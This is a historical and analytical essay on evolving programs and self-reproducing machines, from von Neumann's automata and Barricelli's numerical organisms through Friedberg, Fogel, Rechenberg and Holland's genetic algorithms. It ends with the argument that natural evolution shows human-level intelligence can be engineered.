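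The problem relevant to Turing is finding programs that learn and think. Evolution is a sensible way to search for them if a few changes to a fairly good program can usually make it slightly better. The theorems don't establish whether this is true, and the only evidence Turing offered was the success of natural evolution, which worked on organisms rather than tables of instructions.

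## Von Neumann's self-reproducing machines

In an evolutionary search, a computer copies the candidates, whereas organisms make their own offspring, and some of their distant descendants are far more complex than they were. Turing took this as given. Von Neumann asked how it is possible, and what a machine would need for its descendants to become far more complex than it was.

### From brains to viruses

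Von Neumann's interest in living things began with the brain. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts showed that a network of idealised nerve cells can carry out any operation that someone can describe completely in words. This did not explain how real brains work, and the methods for finding out were crude. Lamm's *Theoreticians as Professional Outsiders* describes a letter of 29 November 1946 in which von Neumann complained to Wiener that neurology was like studying the ENIAC computer with no instrument smaller than about two feet and no tool "more delicate than playing with a fire hose". Istrail and Marcus's *Turing and von Neumann's Brains and their Computers* quotes his admission that "we selected for prompt action the most complicated object under the sun".

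He proposed to start with viruses instead, including the bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. Viruses reproduce, and they are so much smaller than cells that scientists might hope to understand one completely. But a virus can reproduce only by using a cell's equipment for most of the process, so a machine that reproduces itself needs its own version of that equipment. Von Neumann soon set real organisms aside, because nobody understood them well enough, and worked with imaginary machines whose every part he could specify.

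### Complication and its threshold

Von Neumann presented the results at a symposium in Pasadena in September 1948 and in five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. No recording of the Illinois lectures survives. Arthur Burks reconstructed them from a faulty typescript and listeners' notes for von Neumann (1966), *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, so some of the wording is Burks's.

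The lectures set out two opposite statements that both seem obvious. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. In general, an automaton that builds another must contain a complete description of it and the means to carry out that description, so each machine should be simpler than the one that built it. Yet organisms produce others as complicated as themselves, and through evolution simple organisms have had much more complicated descendants.

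Von Neumann accepted that, for the growth of a single human being, a gene needs to contain only a few cues because it acts inside an organism that already exists. This does not explain evolution as a whole, which began with simple things in lifeless surroundings.

Von Neumann used "complication" to mean "the potentiality to do things". An object is highly complicated if it can do very difficult and involved things, however intricate its structure is. A scrapheap may have more parts than a lathe, but it has almost no complication in this sense.

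Von Neumann's answer to the puzzle was that both statements are true, but for machines of different sizes. Below some minimum number of parts, synthesis "degenerates", and automata can build only simpler ones. Above it, an automaton can build others as complex as itself or more so. If properly arranged, the process can become "explosive", with each generation more capable than the last. Von Neumann guessed that the minimum was "in the millions" for automata made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part.

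Von Neumann said he had no good estimate and no measure of complication. He called counting parts "the crudest possible standard", and it doesn't fit his own definition, which is about what a machine can do. He thought a proper measure would come only after people had studied some critical examples in detail, just as physicists had studied simple systems for a long time before they arrived at the right concepts of energy and entropy. The self-reproducing machine was meant to be one of these examples.

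### A machine that builds itself

Von Neumann imagined the machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts. The version he described to friends in June 1948 had eight kinds of parts. Four handled signals. The others were a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracts, a device that welds parts together and one that cuts them apart. The machine identifies a part by touching it. For example, a girder does not pass on a signal, and a muscle contracts when it receives one.

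Von Neumann warned that the choice of parts can make the problem of self-reproduction disappear. If the parts are as capable as whole organisms, there is nothing left to explain, and if they are single atoms, the theorist gets stuck on the details of chemistry. He left out fuel and energy, and admitted that taking the parts as given threw out half the problem, perhaps the more important half.

The machine has three components. The constructor A reads a description of any machine and builds that machine, using up the description as it goes. The copier B turns any description into two identical ones, without building the machine it describes. The control C switches A and B on at the right times. A description is a chain of girders, in which a side piece stands for 1 and its absence for 0. To reproduce, the machine starts with a description of A, B and C.

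| Step | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A machine with one description |
| C has B copy the description | The machine with two descriptions |
| C has A build what one of the descriptions specifies | The old machine, a new machine and one description |
| C attaches the last description to the new machine and cuts both loose | The old machine without a description, and the new machine with one |

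The new machine can now repeat the process, but the old one cannot. Burks pointed out that if B makes three copies, both machines end up with a description. With two copies, at most one machine can reproduce at any time, whereas with three, ten rounds turn one such machine into 1,024, which gives natural selection a population to work on. In his 1948 Pasadena lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann had A build the offspring first and B then copy the description for it, so the parent kept the original.

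The copier, B, gives the offspring a copy of the parent's description, so the description has to cover only A, B and C, not itself. A description that also had to cover itself would grow without end. In von Neumann's later version on a grid of squares, a description takes at least two squares for every square it covers, plus twelve, so a machine of 100 squares needs a description of at least 212. Covering both the machine and that description, at least 312 squares in all, would take at least 636 squares, and the longer description would then have to be covered too.

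A sentence can reproduce itself in the same way: *Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole sentence again, using the quoted words once as a new instruction and once as the text to be copied.

Von Neumann replied that the argument is not circular, even though the machine that C helps to build includes C, because he had defined A, B and C to work with any description before he chose a particular one. Only then did he write the description of A, B and C and attach it to the three parts, none of which can reproduce by itself.

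Von Neumann also considered letting the machine inspect and copy its own body without using a description. In 1949 he thought this would just be harder than copying a description, because the parts of a machine connect in all directions while a description is a simple chain. By 1952 he saw a more serious problem. To find out what state a part is in, the copier has to send it a signal, which may set a working machine in motion and change it during the inspection, whereas a description doesn't change when it is read. He also suspected that self-inspection would lead to logical paradoxes. In 1977 the computer scientist Richard Laing showed that some simple machines can reproduce by inspecting themselves, so the paradoxes are not inevitable.

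Cells also use their DNA in both ways. They read it to make proteins, and they copy it without reading it when they divide. Von Neumann described this dual use five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA. Istrail and Marcus quote the biologist Sydney Brenner as saying one would conclude that Watson and Crick "depended on von Neumann". The remark is ironic in Brenner's memoirs, where he adds that neither side knew of the other's work.

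### Mutations and the added part

The machine described so far only makes more of itself. Von Neumann added a part D, which can be any automaton, and extended the description to cover it. The machine then produces a D as well as a copy of itself. He compared this to a gene, which reproduces and also causes an enzyme to be made.

By a mutation he meant a random change to one element anywhere in the system. The effect depends on where it falls.

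| Place of the change | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A, B or C in the machine | The machine fails to reproduce properly |
| The description of A, B or C | The machine builds an altered offspring, which is sterile |
| D in the machine | The machine has a different D, but its offspring have the old one |
| The description of D | The offspring have a different D, and so do all their descendants |

Changes to A, B or C are usually fatal because reproduction needs all three to work together. If C starts A too early, or fails to release the offspring, the line ends. A change to the description of D doesn't affect these three parts. The parent builds an offspring with the altered part D′ and gives it a copy of the altered description, so the offspring can pass D′ on.

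Complexity can grow in this way because the constructor does not depend on what it builds. A longer description can specify a more complicated D while A, B and C stay the same. In his lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* (Rocha, 2025), Luis Rocha adds that a system with a richer language for its descriptions has more possible varieties.

Von Neumann showed only that such descendants are possible. Most random changes to the description of D will presumably make D worse, and he had no argument that enough changes would make it better. His mutations also alter existing elements of the description, but lasting growth would require descriptions that get longer.

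### The version with 29 states

Von Neumann wanted a version precise enough for proofs, which the floating parts did not allow. Ulam suggested a grid, and von Neumann chose an infinite one made of square cells, each in one of 29 states. At each time step, the same rule updates every cell, based only on the cell's own previous state and those of its four neighbours.

A machine in this world is a pattern of cell states. One state marks an empty cell. Sixteen states carry signals in one of four directions, four combine or split signals, and eight occur briefly while a signal turns an empty cell into a working one. To reproduce, the machine extends an arm of working cells into empty space, builds its offspring cell by cell, and starts it with a single signal.

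Von Neumann began the manuscript in the autumn of 1952 and put it aside about a year later, before finishing the unit that reads the description. Burks corrected the errors, some of them serious, and completed the design for the 1966 book. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, one machine with its description takes up about 200,000 cells. The first version run on a computer, in 1995, was somewhat simplified.

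The manuscript is built around five questions.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| (A) Can an automaton carry out every possible logical operation? | Yes, as Turing had shown in 1936 |
| (B) Can one automaton build another? | Yes |
| (C) Can one automaton build every other, given a description? | Yes |
| (D) Can an automaton build a copy of itself, and other things as well? | Yes |
| (E) Can automata that build automata progress from simpler to more complicated types, and from less to more efficient ones? | Open |

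The answers to (B), (C) and (D) are proofs by example, since Burks's completed design has the abilities in question. Von Neumann never claimed that it was the smallest or the best. He gave (E) only half a page, where he wrote that the question first needed a clearer formulation, above all of "efficiency". He noted that machines spreading across the grid will collide, and that these conflicts might lead to natural selection. He also thought it would be easy to build machines that rewrite their own descriptions in response to experience, so that offspring inherit what their parents learned. He called this a step in the right direction that needed much more analysis.

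The geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested in a draft paper that the organised parts around the machine already contained the information it needed. Von Neumann (1955) replied in a letter of 8 August that the surroundings are the same whatever one wants to build, so they cannot contain the information about any particular machine, and that information must be in the builder. Lederberg (1955) wrote back two days later that any working model would still have considerable information in its available parts. He added that in an experiment he could see only whether reproduction worked. If it failed, he could not tell whether instructions or materials were missing.

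Von Neumann's argument holds for the plan of a particular machine, but Lederberg had a point about the parts, because von Neumann designed the grid's rule to make construction possible. He chose it from the 29^20,511,149 rules possible with 29 states and four neighbours, a number with about 30 million digits. The neurophysiologist John Eccles made a harsher form of this complaint in a 1954 review that Lamm quotes. He called the scheme a caricature of reproduction that assumes a "supervising genius" to design the automata and insert their instructions.

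### Self-copying or growth

Barry McMullin, an engineer at Dublin City University, argued in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* (2000) that von Neumann wanted to explain how machines can give rise to more complicated ones. Most accounts treat von Neumann's work as a proof that machines can copy themselves, which McMullin considered a means to that aim. A machine that only copies itself can be far simpler, and it does not need a constructor able to build anything. The general constructor makes sense if the aim is a family of machines, from simple to complex, that share the same reproductive equipment and are connected by mutations.

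Rocha agrees, and describes von Neumann's goal as finding the minimum complexity needed for evolution by natural selection. He overstates slightly when he writes that von Neumann called self-replication trivial. In the lecture, von Neumann said that growing crystals reproduce themselves by any naive definition, yet nobody is willing to call them self-reproducing. He suggested excluding them by also requiring that a self-reproducing system be able to undergo inheritable mutations, which supports Rocha's main point.

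The 1949 lectures support McMullin and Rocha's reading, since they begin with the growth of complexity and treat self-reproduction as part of the answer. Many readers thought otherwise because nearly all of the 1952–53 manuscript concerns signals, memory and construction. Von Neumann seems to have aimed to explain the growth of complexity but finished only the groundwork. *From Idea to Reality* goes further, presenting self-reproduction and evolution as his means of producing automata that could solve real problems. But the page of von Neumann's book it cites for this contains the five questions, which mention efficiency but no such plan.

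### Self-replicators since von Neumann

Later work showed that copying alone requires only simple parts. In the late 1950s the geneticist Lionel Penrose made wooden tiles that could hook together in two ways. When he shook a row of loose tiles, they stayed unhooked until he added one hooked pair. Then others hooked together in the same way as that pair.

In 1984 Christopher Langton designed a loop of 86 cells on a grid like von Neumann's. Signals run around the loop and make an arm grow and turn until it closes into a second loop, and the same signals pass into the new loop as its instructions. The loop therefore uses its description twice, as von Neumann proposed, but it can build only loops. Sayama and Nehaniv (2024), in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, count it only as self-replication because it does not allow for inherited variation.

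The loops show that self-copying does not need millions of parts. They do not refute von Neumann's guess, because it was about machines that can have more complex descendants. He also said that the number depends on how one defines the parts.

In 1999 Hiroki Sayama modified Langton's rule so that damaged loops dissolve and make room for others. When these "evoloops" collide, their instructions sometimes change, and surviving loops pass the changes on. The variants that reproduce fastest in the crowded space take over without anyone scoring them, which makes this natural selection in von Neumann's sense. But small loops reproduce faster than large ones, so the population evolved towards the smallest size. Genetic analysis showed that the loops kept changing for a long time after that, without becoming larger.

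Something similar happened in Tierra, a world of self-copying programs that the ecologist Thomas Ray started in 1990. His original program had 80 instructions. Its descendants included parasites of 45 instructions, which used their neighbours' copying instructions as a virus uses a cell. Another descendant had only 22 instructions and could still copy itself without help. When only fast copying counts, anything a program doesn't need for copying slows it down, including von Neumann's part D.

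More complicated abilities do evolve when they bring a reward. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues reported on self-copying programs in a system called Avida, which gave extra computing time to programs that performed logical operations on numbers. The hardest operation, comparing two numbers digit by digit and marking where they agree, evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations were also rewarded, and in none of 50 when it alone was rewarded. However, the experimenters had chosen which operations to reward, so programs that could perform them all had nothing further to gain.

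Researchers have tested von Neumann's own design much less. In 2011 Yinusa and Nehaniv changed the machine's description by hand and ran the altered versions. Some changes stopped reproduction, some were harmless and inherited, and some gave more complex offspring that could still reproduce. This confirms von Neumann's account of mutations, but Yinusa and Nehaniv chose the changes themselves. Sayama and Nehaniv still list Darwinian evolution in a population of such machines as an open problem.

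All these experiments began with a designed replicator. In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, most of them at Google, started instead with a "soup" of 131,072 random strings, each 64 bytes long. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, and the rest did nothing. In each round the computer joined random pairs of strings end to end, ran each pair as a single program that could rewrite itself, and separated the halves again. In about 40% of the runs, self-copying programs appeared within 16,000 rounds and quickly took over the soup. Such programs also appeared when the researchers switched off random mutations, because the strings altered one another.

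This partly answers Eccles, since nobody designed these replicators or gave them their instructions. Lederberg's objection still applies, because the language includes instructions that copy a byte. No replicators arose in another language, which has only one kind of instruction. The replicators that did arise copy themselves directly, with no separate constructor and description, so they are closer to Penrose's tiles than to von Neumann's A, B and C.

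In his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), Agüera y Arcas argues that complexity grows mainly when replicators join into larger ones, an idea Barricelli pursued with self-copying numbers in the 1950s. The soup produces more elaborate programs after the first replicators appear, but each program is fixed at 64 bytes, so no single program can keep growing.

None of these systems has shown open-ended growth. Sayama and Nehaniv found that in nearly all the evolving grid worlds they reviewed, one or a few species eventually took over. Changing the environment during a run delays this, though perhaps not indefinitely, and nobody yet knows a general way to prevent it.

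## The first experiments in evolving programs, 1953 to 1975

While von Neumann was designing his machine with 29 states, Nils Barricelli, a visitor to the same institute, was using its new computer to study how the first organisms might have arisen. Nautilus' *Meet the Father of Digital Life* (2014) dates Barricelli's first entry in the computer's logbook to 3 March 1953. He drew his starting numbers from a shuffled pack of playing cards, and the experiment had to fit into about five kilobytes of memory.

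Barricelli was studying biology and had no plan to produce intelligence. He thought that genes descended from independent, virus-like organisms that joined together because they helped each other reproduce. A gene with only two possible forms cannot evolve into much, however often it mutates, but *n* such genes together have 2^*n* combinations, or about 10^30 for 100 genes. Barricelli therefore argued in *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (1962) that self-copying, mutation and selection cannot explain complex organisms unless separate replicators also join together.

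### Numbers that copy themselves

His world was a ring of 512 cells, each empty or holding a whole number. In each generation, the computer applied three rules to the old row to produce a new one.

1. Every number places a copy of itself in the new row, at a distance equal to its own value. A 3 goes three cells to the right and a −3 goes three cells to the left. The original disappears with the old row.
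2. If the old row has a different number in the cell where the copy lands, the first number makes another copy, this time at a distance equal to the other number's value. The same test then applies where that copy lands.
3. If two different numbers land in one cell, the cell stays empty or receives a new number, which is a mutation. Two equal numbers leave one of themselves.

A number on its own therefore moves but never reproduces. The table shows a pair of neighbours, 1 and −1, and a lone −2 over two generations.

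| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | | 1 | −1 | | | | | | −2 |
| Generation 1 | | | | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | | | −2 | | |
| Generation 2 | | | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | × | | | | |

The 1 in cell 5 moves to cell 6. The old row has −1 there, so the 1 also places a copy in cell 4, one cell to the left of where it started. The −1 reaches cells 5 and 7 in the same way, so one pair becomes two. In the second generation, the −2 and a −1 both land in cell 8, so the cell stays empty. Under one of Barricelli's mutation rules, the cell would receive a 3 instead, because the nearest numbers on either side in the row above have the same sign and are three cells apart.

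### Cooperation, parasites and stagnation

Longer patterns formed without anyone designing them. When Barricelli started with only the numbers 5, 1 and −3, they settled within a few generations into a repeating group of eight cells (5, −3, 1, −3, blank, −3, 1, blank), which then copied itself as a unit. He called such groups symbioorganisms. When two met, they could exchange numbers and produce offspring that combined features of both. When he erased a large share of the numbers in several neighbouring groups, the remaining numbers restored the pattern within a few generations.

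Parasites also appeared. In a trial that began with 1s, −1s and blanks chosen by coin toss, he found the group 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, blank. On its own, the group lost its numbers one by one and vanished, but next to the 1, −1 pattern it reproduced normally and gradually destroyed that pattern, its host.

The main difficulty was that evolution stopped. Within a few hundred generations, one simple pattern usually filled the whole ring, and collisions then produced nothing new. Under other mutation rules, a parasite seems to have killed its hosts and then died out without them, leaving disorder that destroyed every new group. Barricelli got further after he limited how fast the simplest numbers could multiply, applied different mutation rules in different parts of the ring, and exchanged stretches of 50 to 100 numbers between parallel rings every 200 or 500 generations.

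With these changes, runs in the mid-1950s lasted more than 5,000 generations. Barricelli tested for progress by putting organisms from different periods into the same ring. One from generation 5,000 completely replaced its relative from generation 1,800 within 24 generations. This is good evidence of adaptation to the ring, but complexity did not keep rising. The winning type reached a repeating pattern 72 numbers long soon after generation 1,800 and then changed more slowly. It also wiped out a rival that had arisen when two species merged, although merging was the central process in Barricelli's theory.

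The results support Barricelli's theory less than he thought. His second rule let a number multiply only alongside a different one, so the experiment could not show whether cooperation would arise without that requirement. Replicators can also get more combinations without joining together, since a single replicator can accidentally duplicate part of its own description and then vary the extra part. Barricelli also admitted that he did not fully understand why his successful runs had worked, and that the same method would probably fail with other combinations of rules.

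According to Cabinet's *Creative Evolution*, Barricelli considered his numbers true organisms. In 1962 he wrote more cautiously that they were not living in the usual sense, but he also denied that they were models. He regarded them as one class of self-reproducing structures and thought that living things might be another.

### A game to play

Barricelli's organisms were good only at occupying a ring of numbers. He wrote that he had to give the genes "some toy bricks to play with", and around 1960 he had them play Tac Tix, a game in which two players take turns removing adjacent counters from a row or column of a square board. When two organisms competed for the same place, an IBM 704 computer interpreted part of each one's numbers as a strategy, played the game between them and let the winner reproduce.

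Over 2,300 generations, the quality of play improved by a small but statistically significant amount. A parasite that never learned to play well also spread, relying on its hosts to win games for it. Unlike the earlier runs, the trial rewarded an ability that copying did not require. Its results give little reason to expect much more than weak play from the method.

Few people read about this work. Barricelli's first report appeared in Italian in 1954 in *Methodos*, a journal that closed ten years later. An English version, *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes*, came out only in October 2026. It confirms that by 1954 he had decided Darwin's principle was insufficient, and that he presented the 1953 runs as promising rather than conclusive. In *A Commentary on Nils Aall Barricelli's "Esempi Numerici di Processi di Evoluzione"*, Taylor and Bianchi (2026) believe the 1954 report was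 the first publication on experiments in computational evolution.

Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, recreated Barricelli's numerical world at a workshop in Copenhagen. In one set of runs, they placed ten random numbers in the middle of a ring of 256 cells and followed them for 512 generations. Organised patterns formed and spread, as Barricelli had reported. These runs used the rule that leaves a cell empty after a collision, so no new numbers could arise and evolution had little variation to act on. They obtained similar patterns on a two-dimensional grid, which Barricelli had discussed but apparently never tried. They also proposed a test of self-repair but did not report carrying it out. Their work confirms that the patterns form, but Barricelli's claims of improvement over thousands of generations still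 need an independent check.

### Friedberg's learning machine

In the summer of 1957, Richard Friedberg, a medical student working at IBM's laboratory in Poughkeepsie, tried to improve actual computer programs. He simulated a small imaginary computer named Herman, whose program had 64 instructions of 14 binary digits each. A "Teacher" gave Herman an input, let the program run and checked the answer. A "Learner" kept two candidate instructions for each of the 64 places in the program. After failures, it changed the program by switching to the other candidate or inserting a random instruction.

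Friedberg had the Learner favour whichever candidate had more often been present when the program succeeded. Only one program existed at a time, so the method was closer to hill climbing than to an evolutionary search with a population. The 128 candidates could form 2^64 programs, or about 18 billion billion, so the method depended on these records of success to find a good combination.

The tasks were tiny, such as copying one binary digit, but Herman made several hundred thousand errors on one of the simplest before it succeeded. The Harvard Crimson reported the work in January 1958 under the hopeful headline *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*, but Friedberg told the newspaper, "I am not satisfied by the way it came about." He said he was as near to his final goal as the person who discovered static electricity on a comb had been to radio.

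Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in *A Learning Machine*, made a series of changes and found that machines that scored their instructions did better than machines that did not. Dividing a problem into parts and solving the easier ones first also helped, because it reduces the number of trials needed. If each of two tasks takes 300,000 random trials on average, solving them separately takes 600,000, but if only a program that solves both gets credit, the expected number is 300,000 times 300,000, or 90 billion.

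### Minsky's criticism

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed these results in 1961. By his account, the first version of the machine had taken about a thousand times as long as testing programs at random. The improved version, which started with some useful instructions in place, was still slightly worse than chance. He thought the improvements had worked mainly by making the search more random.

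Friedberg's comparison and Minsky's verdict can both be right. A machine that scores its instructions may do better than the same machine without scores and still do worse than blind search, if both machines change their programs in a bad enough way. But a learning method has to beat blind search, and Friedberg's did not.

Minsky's explanation was that small changes to a program rarely cause small changes in what it does. Most have no effect, and most of the others ruin the program. He compared the scores of neighbouring programs to a landscape of mesas, flat-topped hills with steep sides. Programs on the same flat stretch score equally, so selection has no basis for favouring one over another.

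A program that copies a digit in two moves shows the difficulty. One instruction must carry the digit from the input to a middle cell, and another must carry it from there to the output. Since the digit is either 0 or 1, a program with only one of these instructions, or neither, is still right half the time by luck. A half-finished program therefore scores no better than a useless one. The score may even mislead, because a correct instruction gets a bad record while the other is missing. Minsky concluded that credit belongs to groups of instructions that work together, and that scoring instructions one at a time should not be expected to succeed.

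He wanted programs to recognise types of problem, use experience from earlier searches and plan, so that they would have far fewer candidates to test. People who preferred evolution could respond by varying something that small changes affected more predictably than machine instructions, combining the successful features of several parents, or waiting for faster computers.

### Varying something other than instructions

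In their 1966 book *Artificial Intelligence through Simulated Evolution*, the San Diego engineers Lawrence Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh described the most direct attempt to evolve intelligence. They took prediction to be the core of intelligent behaviour and evolved finite-state machines, which are like Turing's 1936 machines but without the tape. Each machine is a table that gives an output and the next state for every combination of current state and incoming symbol.

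The computer showed each machine a sequence of symbols and scored its predictions of what came next. It then made offspring from the machines by changing an output, a transition or the starting state, or by adding or removing a state. It kept the better half of the parents and offspring. Every altered table still describes a machine that runs, and changing one of the ten entries in a table with five states and two symbols affects behaviour only when the machine reaches that entry. Small changes in the design therefore caused small changes in behaviour much more often than they did in Herman.

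One task was to predict whether each successive whole number is prime. When the score included a penalty for size, the search ended with a single-state machine that always answered "not prime". This answer scored well because only 168 of the first 1,000 numbers are prime, so it is right 83% of the time. When Fogel's group gave more credit for identifying primes, the machines seemed to pick up divisibility by 2 and 3. The representation let selection improve the machines gradually, but a machine with a fixed number of states cannot count without limit, so it could never have recognised all primes.

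In Berlin, the engineering students Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel evolved physical objects instead of programs. In 1964 Rechenberg put a plate with five hinges in a wind tunnel. Each hinge had 51 positions, so there were about 345 million possible shapes. He began with a zigzag, changed the hinges at random and kept a new shape only if it had less drag. After a few hundred trials the plate was almost flat, and a flat plate was already known to have the least drag. Schwefel later evolved a nozzle for a mixture of steam and water by exchanging metal rings. Its efficiency rose from 55% to nearly 80%, and the final shape had bulges that no engineer had proposed.

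These evolution strategies, as they called them, suit quantities such as angles and lengths because a slight change of angle nearly always changes the drag only slightly. Rechenberg also advised making the changes larger if more than a fifth of them succeed, and smaller if fewer do. Very small changes improve a smooth design about half the time but gain almost nothing, while large ones rarely succeed but gain more when they do. The rule gives little guidance on one of Minsky's mesas, where most changes make no difference.

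### Combining parents

Evolution can get stuck even when scores change smoothly. Hans Bremermann, a mathematician at Berkeley, used it to solve systems of linear equations and reported in 1962 that the search often stopped far from the answer. For the equations *x* = *y* and *x* + *y* = 2, for example, the error could be measured as 10 × |*x* − *y*| + |*x* + *y* − 2|. At *x* = 0 and *y* = 0 the error is 2. Changing either number alone increases the error, because the first term grows ten times as fast as the second can shrink. Raising both by the same amount reduces the error until they reach the solution, where both are 1.

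Bremermann tried combining two or more parents to escape points where no single change helped, with mixed success. Barricelli had met the same obstacle in his ring. Nautilus quotes his observation that most of the new varieties that spread came from crossing, although mutations were much more frequent. Once an organism suited its surroundings well, any single change made it worse, and only two changes at once could improve it.

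John Holland of the University of Michigan made recombination the centre of his theory. His students began testing such methods in the 1960s. Weinberg and Berkus (1971) planned to let a simulated cell adapt through crossover, mutation and two other operations taken from genetics. Holland's 1975 book, *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, gave a mathematical account of what he called genetic algorithms, which work on a population of strings.

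Holland calculated how short patterns within the strings spread. Suppose that strings of ten digits with a certain pair of neighbouring digits score 20% above average and so leave 1.2 times the average number of offspring. Crossover cuts a string at one of nine places, so it separates the pair in one case out of nine. If mutation is rare, the pattern therefore grows by a factor of at least 1.2 × 8/9, or about 1.07, per generation. If the advantage lasts, the pattern becomes at least 3.6 times as common in 20 generations. When the two digits are at opposite ends of the string, every cut separates them, so growth is no longer guaranteed. Holland inferred that genetic algorithms find good short patterns and assemble them into longer ones.

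This would answer Minsky's point about credit, since selection would reward groups of instructions rather than single ones. But the groups have to raise the score before they form complete programs, and instructions that work well together have to be close together. In the early 1990s Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and Holland himself tested the idea on a problem they had designed to suit it, with 64 digits in eight blocks and credit for each completed block. The genetic algorithm needed about 61,000 trials, while a search with one parent and only mutation needed about 6,000. When a good block spread through the population, wrong digits elsewhere in the same strings spread with it. Recombination does speed up some other searches, such as the search for shortest routes.

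### Faster computers

More computing helps much less if the score gives no guidance. A computer a thousand times faster can then find programs only ten binary digits longer, because each digit doubles the number of candidates and 2^10 is about 1,000. If the score counts every correct digit, the same increase in speed extends the search from 100 digits to about 40,000. A good representation is therefore still necessary, and faster computers make it much more valuable.

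Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, had both advantages. He used a computer with 65,536 processors to evolve sorting networks, which are fixed lists of comparisons that put numbers in order. A network with one comparison removed or altered still sorts many inputs correctly, so the search can reward partial success. For 16 numbers, his first searches found no network with fewer than 65 comparisons. He then evolved a second population, made up of test cases that scored well by exposing faults in the networks. These "parasites" kept the search from stalling at mediocre designs, and the best network it found needed 61 comparisons, one more than the best designed by people.

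Thomas Ray also changed the representation when he built Tierra. He used only 32 instructions and removed numerical addresses, so a random change could no longer send a program to a meaningless place in memory. Koza's use of complete expressions serves the same purpose. These cases support Minsky's diagnosis of Friedberg's machine but count against concluding that programs in general cannot evolve. By 1975, however, nobody had evolved a program that did anything close to the intellectual work Turing had in mind.

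### Who knew of Turing's proposal

Most of these people seem to have come to evolution independently. *Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015) counts perhaps ten independent origins. Barricelli had published his hypothesis about genes in 1947, three years before Turing's paper, and took it from Russian biologists who had explained the origin of cells by symbiosis. His 1962 paper cites von Neumann's lecture on automata but nothing by Turing. Von Neumann knew of the experiments, since he invited Barricelli to Princeton, according to a passage by the physicist Freeman Dyson in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Nils A. Barricelli*.

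Rechenberg and Schwefel began with a problem of designing shapes. Holland had studied with Arthur Burks, who completed von Neumann's work on self-reproduction, and he credited a 1930 book on natural selection by the statistician R. A. Fisher. It is less clear what Friedberg, Bremermann and Fogel had read. A widely used collection, *Computers and Thought*, reprinted Turing's 1950 paper in 1963, so AI researchers after that could easily have seen his comparison with evolution. But there is no clear sign that any of these projects started from it. Turing's 1948 remarks on genetical search cannot have influenced the projects, because all of them were already under way when his report appeared.

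## Does natural evolution show that intelligence can be built?

Nobody had evolved an intelligent program by 1975, but natural evolution had produced intelligent people without a plan or an experimenter. Many writers conclude from this that engineers can produce intelligence too.

1. An unguided process, evolution, produced human intelligence.
2. Engineers can copy that process or improve on it.
3. So engineers can produce human-level intelligence.

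Biologists do not seriously doubt the first premise. The second is harder to judge, because evolution may have succeeded on Earth only through enormous luck, or by using more resources than any engineer could obtain.

### Turing's wolf

In his 1948 report, Turing took evolution's success as support for his view of thinking as search, but he warned against supposing that intelligence evolves easily. Fairly simple genes can produce a largely random cortex, but Turing did not think this meant that intelligent species should be common, because a human cortex is almost useless until something organizes it. A wolf that acquired one by mutation would probably have no advantage over other wolves. The mutation might help "parrot-like wolves" that could already speak, if it had spread through a small community, because they could then pass information from one generation to the next.

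Turing called this idea speculative. If he was right, evolution needed a suitable community as well as a suitable mutation, so its success may have taken some luck. Engineers need less luck because they can keep a promising learner and teach it, whereas natural selection tends to eliminate a large brain that uses energy and brings no benefit yet.

### The argument in its modern form

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that evolution works without intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should in principle be able to produce intelligence much faster. He concluded that human-level AI will arrive "before long", by which he meant within centuries, unless disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops it. He thought it more likely than not to arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

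Chalmers listed several ways to resist the argument. Evolution might have had supernatural help, or needed a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or needed an enormous amount of luck. To clarify the dispute, he reworded the first premise to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who thinks evolution needed extraordinary luck has to reject this version. Chalmers still found it plausible, but gave no evidence about how much luck was involved.

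Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, describe two versions of the argument. In the first, blind evolution could find intelligence, so the problem cannot be extremely difficult and engineers will probably solve it by some method. This version needs separate evidence that engineers are good at solving such problems, and people who are confident enough of that don't need the argument from evolution. In the second, engineers will be able to run an evolutionary search on computers fast enough to match what natural selection did. That claim depends on how much computing the search would take.

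Both versions assume that intelligence was not exceedingly hard for evolution to produce. The fact that it evolved on Earth is weaker evidence for this than it seems.

### Every observer finds that intelligence evolved

Suppose that a million planets have life, and that two hypotheses seem equally likely beforehand. Under the first, intelligence evolves easily and arises on half of the planets. Under the second, it is so hard to evolve that it arises on only one planet.

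| | Intelligence is easy | Intelligence is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Planets where it arises | 500,000 | 1 |
| Chance of finding it on a planet picked at random | 50% | 0.0001% |
| Share of intelligent species that find it arose on their own planet | 100% | 100% |

If an astronomer picked one planet at random and found intelligent life there, the odds would move from even to 500,000 to 1 in favour of the easy hypothesis. But people did not pick Earth at random. They could only have made their observation from a planet where intelligence had evolved, whichever hypothesis is true, so it seems to leave the odds even. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

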